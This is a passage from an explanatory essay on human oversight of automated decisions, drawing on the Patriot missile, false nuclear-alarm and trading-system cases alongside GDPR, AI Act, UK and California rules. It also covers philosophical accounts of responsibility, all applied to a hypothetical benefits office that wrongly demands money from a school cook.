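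The Patriot units also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. That record has to be weighed against the two friendly aircraft, which accounted for 18% of the 11 American engagements in Hawley (2007), *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

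The board blamed the mismatch between a system built for heavy missile attacks and airspace full of friendly aircraft. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days the board studied, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile engaged. With so many chances to misidentify an aircraft, even a very small error rate could lead to deaths. The board recommended giving operators more control, improving identification, and setting up protected routes for returning aircraft. The last two would save time during an attack because people would have done part of the work beforehand.

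After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force tightened control by letting Patriot units fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. Luckily for the people it had been protecting, no more ballistic missiles came.

### Missile warnings that officers doubted

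American officers had a little more time when their computers displayed warnings of nuclear attacks in 1979 and 1980. A missile launched from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. Unlike the Patriot crew, the officers also had a separate source of information to check.

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live warning system, as Congress's auditor, the GAO, later confirmed. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the best-known account of that night, by former CIA director Robert Gates. In Gates's telling, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski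 knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The aide's notes from the time, published in 2020, cast doubt on whether the early-morning call took place, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

The events of 3 June 1980 are better documented. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes what happened. Satellites and radars sent data to NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, whose computers analysed it. Another device turned the results into messages for other command posts. To test the lines, that device constantly sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would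 go. A faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

At about 2:26 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller told bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Later, a screen at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines.

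Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the warnings were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The satellites and the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to each command post as well as through NORAD. The officers could therefore compare NORAD's output with the data it had received, which the caseworker who sees only "overpayment, €450" cannot do.

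These officers were also used to false alarms. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences to discuss signals or changes to the sensors, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats. The Patriot crew had trained mainly to recognise threats, and hardly at all to identify false alarms.

The early responses were reversible, which gave the officers more time. Crews could start their engines within moments and shut them down again, while dispatching bombers to attack required further decisions by senior leaders. An organisation that divides its response this way can act on weak evidence at first and demand stronger evidence before it does anything irreversible. But a reversible step can still go ahead after someone has established that the alarm is false. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed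 that there was no threat.

The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on the night of 26 September 1983, when its satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more and told his superiors it was a false alarm, before radar could confirm that no missiles were coming. He was right, but he relied on an assumption about American plans, and an attack that began with a few missiles would have looked much the same to him.

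Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the American system had worked, and that the country had not come close to nuclear war. They still wondered whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if false data had preceded it. The National Security Archive reports that Stanford's Scott Sagan was less reassured. If the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, officers might have been readier to believe them. Successful checks on quiet nights are good evidence that people can catch such errors, but much weaker evidence that they would catch them when an attack seems likely.

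The danger could also have spread from one country's chain to the other's. The United States readied its bombers as a precaution to gain time, but Soviet warning systems might have detected this and treated it as preparation for a strike, which could have left the Soviet side less time to respond. When reporters asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction in 1980, an official could not assure them that it wouldn't happen.

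### How to gain time

Most remedies either make H longer or relieve people of a task during the emergency. Suppose a fault makes all of program C's next 5,000 demands wrong. Staff need three hours to notice the problem and another hour to understand it and stop the program.

| Arrangement | Wrongful demands sent |
|---|---|
| Program C sends all 5,000 within minutes | 5,000 |
| It sends at most 100 an hour | About 400 |
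| It stops after 200 a day until the director restarts it | 200 |
| It sends nothing until a person releases the batch | None, if that person notices the fault |

The limits protect people even if nobody recognises the fault in time, but they also delay correct demands. Sending the full batch takes 50 hours at 100 an hour, or 25 days at 200 a day. Such delays are usually tolerable for debts, but less so for benefit payments.

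In June 2010, the SEC approved rules that paused trading in a share on all American exchanges for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Because every exchange had to stop, the market could not carry on while only some firms paused. From 2013, exchanges replaced these rules with limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the band's edge. A pause also has to start early enough. Market-wide circuit breakers already existed in May 2010, but the Flash Crash never reached their thresholds.

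**Order limits.** The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear mistaken or duplicated. The rule applied to Knight when the firm's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had decided that the firm met the rule after a review that didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error in the annual certificate, Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

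The SEC thought a second technician could have prevented Knight's losses by checking the installation. That check might have taken minutes in July, when no orders depended on it. Setting limits in advance also lets people make decisions before the program runs, while they have time.

After the 1980 alarms, NORAD changed its test messages to stop them resembling attack warnings, and added a screen showing what it was sending to others. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers, under most conditions. These changes helped people recognise errors faster. Showing caseworkers both months of wages would do the same.

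**A required human act** can hold the process for as long as the person needs, provided that waiting does no harm. The F-18 case shows that the act must also have one clear meaning. A button labelled "ready" is a poor safeguard if pressing it fires a missile. Similarly, a caseworker who clicks "reviewed" may not realise that this starts the deductions. The screen should state what will happen next, and preparing an action and carrying it out should require separate commands.

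Cancelling trades after the Flash Crash undid some of its worst results. But the possibility of cancellation had made some firms reluctant to trade that afternoon, because they didn't know which trades would stand. In response, regulators set clearer standards for cancelling trades. For the benefits office, the equivalent would be a published promise to refund wrongful deductions within, say, two days.

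### Rules on human control of weapons

When Hawley wrote *Patriot Wars*, American air-defence systems had been required to have "positive human control" for about 20 years. He said nobody had ever clearly defined the requirement, and that in practice officials accepted little more than a person sitting at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

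The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It also exempts some supervised systems from its special senior review if they defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption allows for the second deadline the Patriot crew faced, but it applies in situations where a supervisor has the least time to correct a mistake.

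International commitments on autonomous weapons have been weaker. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on them, but the resolution did not commit countries to any particular form of human control.

Governments have been more definite about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a political commitment, with no inspections to verify it. The following month, the United States adopted a law stating that its use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

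Such commitments matter because the Soviet Union partly automated nuclear launch in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system could pass on launch orders if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the country's leaders, though a few officers in a bunker still had a part in the process. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that so much depended on so few people and so much automation.

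Promising that a person will decide also doesn't give that person more time. In the late 1970s, American planners adopted the option of launching missiles before incoming ones could destroy them. Blair thought this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. Taking missiles off high alert would lengthen the time between a false warning and an irreversible launch. Defenders of high alert worry that a president will wait for confirmation and lose the missiles on the ground.

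## Which link in the chain is the decision in law?

Military directives govern missile crews, but when a bank or benefits office has to involve a person, the reason is usually data protection law, which applies to "decisions". In the school cook's case, program A reported a mismatch, program B labelled it an overpayment, and program C sent a letter demanding €450. A lawyer could argue that any of these results was the decision. If the decision was program C's letter, the office might comply by having a caseworker review each letter before it goes out. But if it was program B's label, the decision existed before the caseworker saw anything.

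### Article 22 of the GDPR

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the rule to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from assessing human behaviour solely by automated processing. The GDPR has contained a broader version since it took effect in May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are "based solely on automated processing". Its wording describes a right, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only under one of these exceptions:

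- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under every exception, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

A benefits agency would normally need a law authorising its automated decisions, because it has no contract with claimants and people who depend on the money can hardly refuse consent. If a statute authorised automatic demands and gave the cook a way to object, the office could send her the letter under Article 22 without anyone reading it first.

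An office can also avoid the article by adding a reviewer, which is the weakness Green criticised. But Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that the reviewer's involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review".

Authorities enforce the article when no human reviews a decision. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without human intervention. Blocked drivers could not earn money through the platform. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber controlled every step from the rating to the blocked account, so the Dutch authority didn't have to work out whose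 decision it was. Working that out is much harder when one company produces a score and another acts on it.

### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other customers how likely people are to pay. It predicts a person's behaviour from how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong.

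SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether a score could itself be an automated decision.

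The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, answered yes on 7 December 2023. The Court went through the conditions in Article 22:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will meet their payments.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and nobody disputed this.
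3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

Producing a score about a person is therefore an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with that person.

The Court considered whether SCHUFA produced the score automatically and what effect the score had at the bank. On this reasoning, Article 22 still covers the score when a bank employee signs every refusal, provided that the bank draws strongly on it. The designer of a decision chain can't rely on a person at the last link to make an earlier automated result lawful.

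The Court was trying to prevent a "lacuna in legal protection". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank to explain it, but a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA does know, but it would owe her no explanation because it had made no decision. The Court saw a risk that two organisations could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

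The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law authorised credit scores and contained the necessary safeguards, so the judgment did not itself ban the scores. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, partly because the German statute regulated how organisations use a score but not how agencies produce one, and the CJEU had now found a decision at that earlier link in the chain.

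Suppose an independent company runs program B and sells its labels to the benefits office. If the office demands money after nearly every "overpayment" label, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that each label is a decision, although that case concerned contracts, not benefits. The company would then need a legal basis for producing the labels and would owe the cook an explanation. The same argument might extend to program A, since program B acts on A's mismatches. But the Court considered only one score and one kind of user, and didn't settle how far up a chain a decision can be.

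If the office runs all three programs itself, it can't say that another organisation has the information. The demand is then the office's own decision, and the mismatch and the label are part of how it reached that decision.

The judgment also applies to program A's filter in another way. The CJEU explained that a law authorising automated decisions must include measures to correct inaccurate data and keep the risk of errors low. A filter that drops February causes errors whether or not its output counts as a decision. But a duty to keep data accurate helps less in the cook's case, where every figure was true.

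### Answering for how a customer uses a score

Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) criticises the ruling for making the legal status of SCHUFA's score depend on what somebody else does with it. OQ's score of 85.96% is a decision if a bank refuses everyone below 90%, but it may not be if the bank treats it as one factor among many. Yet the agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know which bank will receive the score. Landlords, employers and insurers also use such scores.

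Genicot welcomes the ruling despite this problem and suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision. He points to the United States, where the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered the scores, regardless of how lenders use them. Genicot's rule would be easier to follow because agencies wouldn't have to predict how lenders would use their scores, but it would also burden agencies whose scores make little difference.

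An agency has some control over how its customers use its scores, though holding it responsible for their conduct does seem odd. It can ask them how they use the scores, and its contracts can forbid automatic refusals. The bank can be responsible too, since its refusal may be a second automated decision. Article 22 doesn't settle how the two should divide liability for a mistake.

"Draws strongly" is also hard to measure. The refusal rate among applicants with low scores can overstate how much the scores matter. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 such applicants, but its staff would have refused 90 of those 95 anyway because of their income. The scores changed only five results. A better measure is how often a different score would have led to a different answer. The bank could estimate this by having staff decide a sample of old applications without seeing the scores.

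### Explaining the whole calculation

The CJEU returned to credit scores on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, and her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She wanted to know how the check had produced this result.

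The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen). She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, according to a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision, which a mathematical formula alone would not do. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

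Companies can no longer refuse further explanation just by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA had done with OQ. Rijo explains that they must submit such a claim to the competent authority or court. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

The value of this right to the cook depends on how much of the chain the explanation covers. If the office told her only that program B's estimate was above its cutoff, that would be true but almost useless to her. If the explanation began with program A, she would learn that the office had compared March and dropped any month in which the tax figure was lower. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result would be better still. For example, the office could tell her that it would have found no mismatch if the tax record had shown €900 in each month.

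The Court's wording supports the fuller explanation. It requires an explanation of the procedure that led to a specific result, and the result she is challenging is a debt. But she has to ask for that explanation, usually after the demand has arrived. A list of the data used would show only March, so she would have to notice for herself that February was missing.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

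Article 22 applies to decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems. It classes some uses as high-risk, including public authorities' use of AI to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

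A supervisor on the loop could satisfy Article 14 without examining each result, if the system and her position let her step in effectively. The article requires closer review for remote biometric identification, such as a program that picks out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

This two-person check has an unusually precise place in the chain, after the match and before any action. However, EU or national law may waive it as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The waiver could cover police searches, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

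In the benefits office, the Act's reach depends partly on how each program works:

- **Program A** compares names and figures. If it only follows rules that people wrote, it probably isn't an AI system under the Act. If its name-matching uses machine learning, the office might argue that it performs only a narrow preparatory task, an exemption that isn't available for systems that profile people. The two-person check doesn't apply, because the program uses no biometric data, although a mistaken identity could cost the cook just as much.
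- **Program B** is probably high-risk if it learned to classify mismatches from past cases, since the office uses it to reclaim benefits.
- **Program C** sends letters according to fixed rules, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover it.

The fault that harmed the cook lay in program A's filter, which Article 14 may not cover. A related duty might apply, which requires an organisation that controls the data going into a high-risk system to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A record that includes March but never February arguably fails that standard for a benefit that depends on when people earn their pay.

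### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the result, and offers human review. Decisions based on sensitive information remain more restricted, so a disability benefit decision that uses health records would face a stricter test than the cook's.

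The Act calls a decision solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, explains what makes involvement meaningful. The reviewer must be trained in how the system works and where it fails, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. The review must happen for each person before the decision takes effect.

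Under that test, several of the benefits office's possible arrangements would still count as fully automated. A caseworker who approves 400 demands after seeing only labels and amounts hasn't considered the relevant data. If staff check a random sample of 200 flags out of 5,000, the other 4,800 decisions have no meaningful human involvement, because the ICO doesn't accept spot checks. A caseworker on the loop who removes odd demands from a list is involved only in the cases she assesses. The guidance also excludes people who only design or build a system, so the person who chose program B's cutoff doesn't count as human involvement, even if one accepts the argument that whoever sets the rule has already made the decision.

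Reviewing the 600 riskiest flags prevented more wrongful demands per hour than reviewing all 5,000, yet the other 4,400 decisions would still be automated in law. The office may still make those decisions if it gives the people affected the safeguards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human *involvement*, which comes before the decision, from human *intervention*, a review that a person can request afterwards. The cook would be entitled only to intervention, so under British law she could get the mistake corrected, but nobody would be required to prevent it.

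The draft guidance is less clear about which link is the decision. The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what happens or engage someone's rights. Applying a simple rule that a person has set doesn't count. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and has a system turn away the others. By that definition, program B's label is a decision because B evaluates the cook's data, while program C only carries out an instruction. Program A's filter looks like a rule that a person set. The guidance leaves unclear how it would treat a long series of fixed rules, such as the logic trees behind Michigan's fraud findings. Such rules can do as much harm as a statistical model.

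The CJEU decided SCHUFA after Brexit, so it doesn't bind British courts, but they may take it into account. A score that leads another company to refuse a loan would also fit the regulator's broad definition.

The test is demanding, but in its draft impact assessment the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### California's definition of a reviewer

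Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, under which technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

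These requirements match most of what makes an intervention competent:

| What the reviewer needs | EU AI Act | UK draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Has training in the system's logic, output, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | The system's design must support effective oversight | Considers the data and factors behind the decision | Analyses the output and other relevant information |
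| Authority | Can disregard or reverse the output | Can change the decision | Can make or change the decision |
| Time | No set amount | No set amount, but the review must come first | No set amount |

None of the three sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. A regulator could still argue that someone who spends four seconds on a file hasn't analysed it. That argument would be easier to make if the office recorded review times, and the UK guidance tells organisations to record how a person took part.

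A business that meets California's standard is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, according to Littler, an employment law firm. Otherwise, it must tell people beforehand how the technology works and explain their rights to opt out and get information (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). The exemption gives businesses a reason to employ capable reviewers, but also to exaggerate the abilities of weak ones.

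California's definition covers fixed rules more clearly than the UK's draft guidance does. Littler gives the example of a simple program that rejects job applicants who lack a certificate. So if a Californian lender used the benefits office's chain to refuse loans, it couldn't treat program A or program C as outside the definition just because people wrote the rules they follow. The duties apply to the business that uses the technology to make a significant decision, here the lender. Unlike the SCHUFA ruling, California's rules don't treat a separate company's score as a decision in itself merely because the lender relies on it.

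These rules would not help the cook, however. The law they are based on regulates businesses, not public agencies, and its significant decisions are about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. If a state benefits office ran all three programs without anyone reviewing the results, these rules would not apply, though other laws might restrict it.

### What applies in December 2026

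| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | In force with its original wording | None set, because the proposed changes are still before EU legislators |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Adopted, but the duties don't apply yet | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | A statutory code, not expected to take effect before 2027 |
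| California's rules | In effect since 1 January 2026, but businesses don't yet have to follow the part on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 for that part |

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the AI part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its technology laws. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics and access to essential services among the areas that now have until December 2027, so the postponement covers both the two-person check and program B. Some systems already on the market by then will also get a grace period. Until these duties apply, a claimant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

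Another part of the Omnibus would amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Business groups welcomed the clarification. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected to moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

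The change would help lenders more than the benefits office, which relies on a statute rather than a contract. It also wouldn't settle the question in SCHUFA of which link is the decision.

The change may not survive. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, discussed a compromise draft in February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summary of that position in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers research, sensitive data and cookies, among other subjects, but includes no change to automated decisions. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position, according to The Brussels Times'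 *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) confirms that the state's rules on automated decisions start in January 2027. In the UK, the new articles don't apply to decisions made before February 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* explains that courts will have to take the ICO's planned code into account, which gives the code more weight than guidance.

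The code will also have to deal with chains that change from case to case. On 8 October 2026 the UK regulator, by then renamed the Information Commission, asked for evidence on AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports the regulator's concern that an agent may gather information from different sources and pass it to different agents each time it runs. The regulator questions whether a general explanation at the start is enough, and suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a fixed purpose and permissions. If the benefits office replaced its three programs with such agents, it might not know until afterwards which of them had turned a late payment into a debt.

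## Who answers for the outcome of a chain?

Registering each AI agent to an owner, as the British regulator suggests, would tell the school cook whom to complain to, but it would not settle whether that owner deserves the blame. People usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person's actions led to it and the person understood the situation well enough. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) calls these the causal condition and the epistemic condition.

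In the benefits office, at least four people could have prevented the demand for €450, but each lacked a fact that would have given them a reason to act.

| Person | What they could have done | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst for program A | Kept February in the report | That program B treats a mismatch as evidence of a debt |
| Engineer at program B's supplier | Added a label for late wages | That program A drops months in which the tax figure is lower |
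| Caseworker | Stopped the letter | What lay behind the label |
| Director | Tested the three programs together | How they interact |

Ignorance excuses some of these people more than others. The caseworker's screen did not show her February, but the director could have asked how the programs fitted together before she connected them. So we cannot conclude that nobody is responsible until we have asked what each person should have found out.

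### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias popularized the term "responsibility gap" in an argument about machines that learn. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine answers for it because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use can change its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do, and Matthias thought it unfair to blame them for it. Society could give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that, by traditional standards, no one is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

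One reply is that people who knowingly use an unpredictable machine can answer for taking that risk, as the owner of a dangerous dog does. Matthias's argument also fits the cook's case badly, because anyone with access could have read the rule that dropped February. Her case is closer to the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Limits on what a program may learn would help with Matthias's problem, but not with the cook's, where four people never shared what they knew with each other.

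When responsibility is hard to place, people often blame whoever was nearest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish objects to explanations that consider only those mistakes, just as Green objects when police chiefs blame officers for a false facial-recognition match.

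*Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2022) describes how office workers get into this position. When managers introduce a program, some of the power over decisions passes to outside developers who know less about the daily work. The staff keep final responsibility, and their employers often expect them to get through more cases in the same time. The paper's rule is that the responsibility an employer assigns must never exceed a person's practical power to decide. By that rule, the caseworker might answer for ignoring the cook's phone call, but not for program A's filter.

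### When software narrows the choice

Faas and colleagues tested whether overseers feel less responsible when software restricts what they can do. They had 274 people each watch ten 40-second videos of delivery drone flights. In every flight the drone got into trouble, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

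In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with more, and felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Restricting people's actions improved their decisions only when it left a single action, which is a problem for anyone who wants overseers to be both accurate and responsible.

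Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. Their ratings of the AI's responsibility differed somewhat between people with one action and people with six, although the paper's abstract reports no change. Participants generally gave the AI some responsibility, which conflicts with most philosophical accounts, since these hold that a computer lacks the capacities of a moral agent.

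The experiment measured how responsible the participants felt, and other people might have judged them differently. A manager or a court could still blame an overseer who had only one button, which is when a moral crumple zone is most unfair. The participants were not experts, no real drone crashed, and nobody asked them about the overseer's employer.

The result suggests an easy way to make staff feel responsible: leave them a second option, whether or not it helps. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Even participants with only one action could formally reject it, but people in all groups rejected all the actions they were offered in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. A caseworker who can stop a letter has a more useful option, because stopping it protects the claimant.

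### Several owners

The analyst, the caseworker and the director at least work for one employer. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) considers chains in which each organisation keeps control of its own program and supplies it to others as a service. Typically no single organisation controls the whole chain. Even a home thermostat may rely on a weather service that relies on someone else's thermometers.

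The chain may also change from one case to the next. For example, a service that detects a face in a video may send it to a second company's service to identify the person, and the result may prompt a third system to raise an alarm. Each organisation may know little about others even one or two steps away, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the *accountability horizon*. A customer who notices odd results may not be able to tell where they come from.

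Unequal bargaining power makes this worse. A large provider with millions of customers depends very little on any one of them, so a benefits office that wants to see or change the provider's settings may get only a standard contract.

Cobbe and colleagues describe accountability as a relationship in which an organisation explains its conduct to somebody who can impose consequences. Accountability fails if the wrong organisation is held to account. For example, fining the benefits office won't correct program B if only the supplier can change it. European data protection law solves part of this problem by allowing several organisations to be responsible for the same processing, jointly or separately. The SCHUFA ruling can also place duties on a company that only supplies a score.

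The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general test in 2018, drawing on the debate about autonomous weapons. A system is under *meaningful human control* if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

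Suppose the tax authority owns the pay records, a supplier owns program B, and the benefits office owns programs A and C. Each program did what its own makers wanted, but the chain fails the tracking condition. The relevant reason is that the benefit rules count pay in the month a person earns it, and the chain would have sent the cook the same letter whether she had earned extra money or her employer had paid late.

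The chain fails the tracing condition too. A tax official understands the records but has never heard of the demand. The supplier's engineer understands the cutoff but thinks her job ends with the label. The director accepts that she answers for the letters but doesn't know how the programs interact.

To meet both conditions, the office would need to include February's wages in the comparison and make sure that the director, or someone working for her, properly understands the chain. It would not need anyone to approve each letter, and a caseworker's signature would meet neither condition. The test is less helpful when the owners want different things, because somebody must first decide whose reasons count. For example, a program that responds perfectly to a finance ministry's wish for savings may still ignore the law.

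### Shared responsibility

Two papers from 2026 question the search for one responsible person. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) points out that responsibility includes duties to look after something and to justify one's actions to the people affected, as well as liability for past harm. A person in the loop who can't find out how an AI system reached a result can at best explain why the organisation uses the system.

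Buddeberg draws on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Apel held that everyone shares responsibility for discovering common problems and making sure that somebody deals with them. Young argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust arrangement shares responsibility for changing it, to a degree that depends on their power. She included the victims, who often know most about what is wrong.

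In the benefits office, the analyst could no longer say that letters are another department's business. If she suspects that other programs misuse her mismatches, she should say so. But the powerful can use shared responsibility as an excuse, and helping to reform the system that wrongly billed her is a lot to expect of a school cook. Apel and Young both meant shared responsibility to supplement individual responsibility, so a director who ignored the analyst's warning would still be individually responsible.

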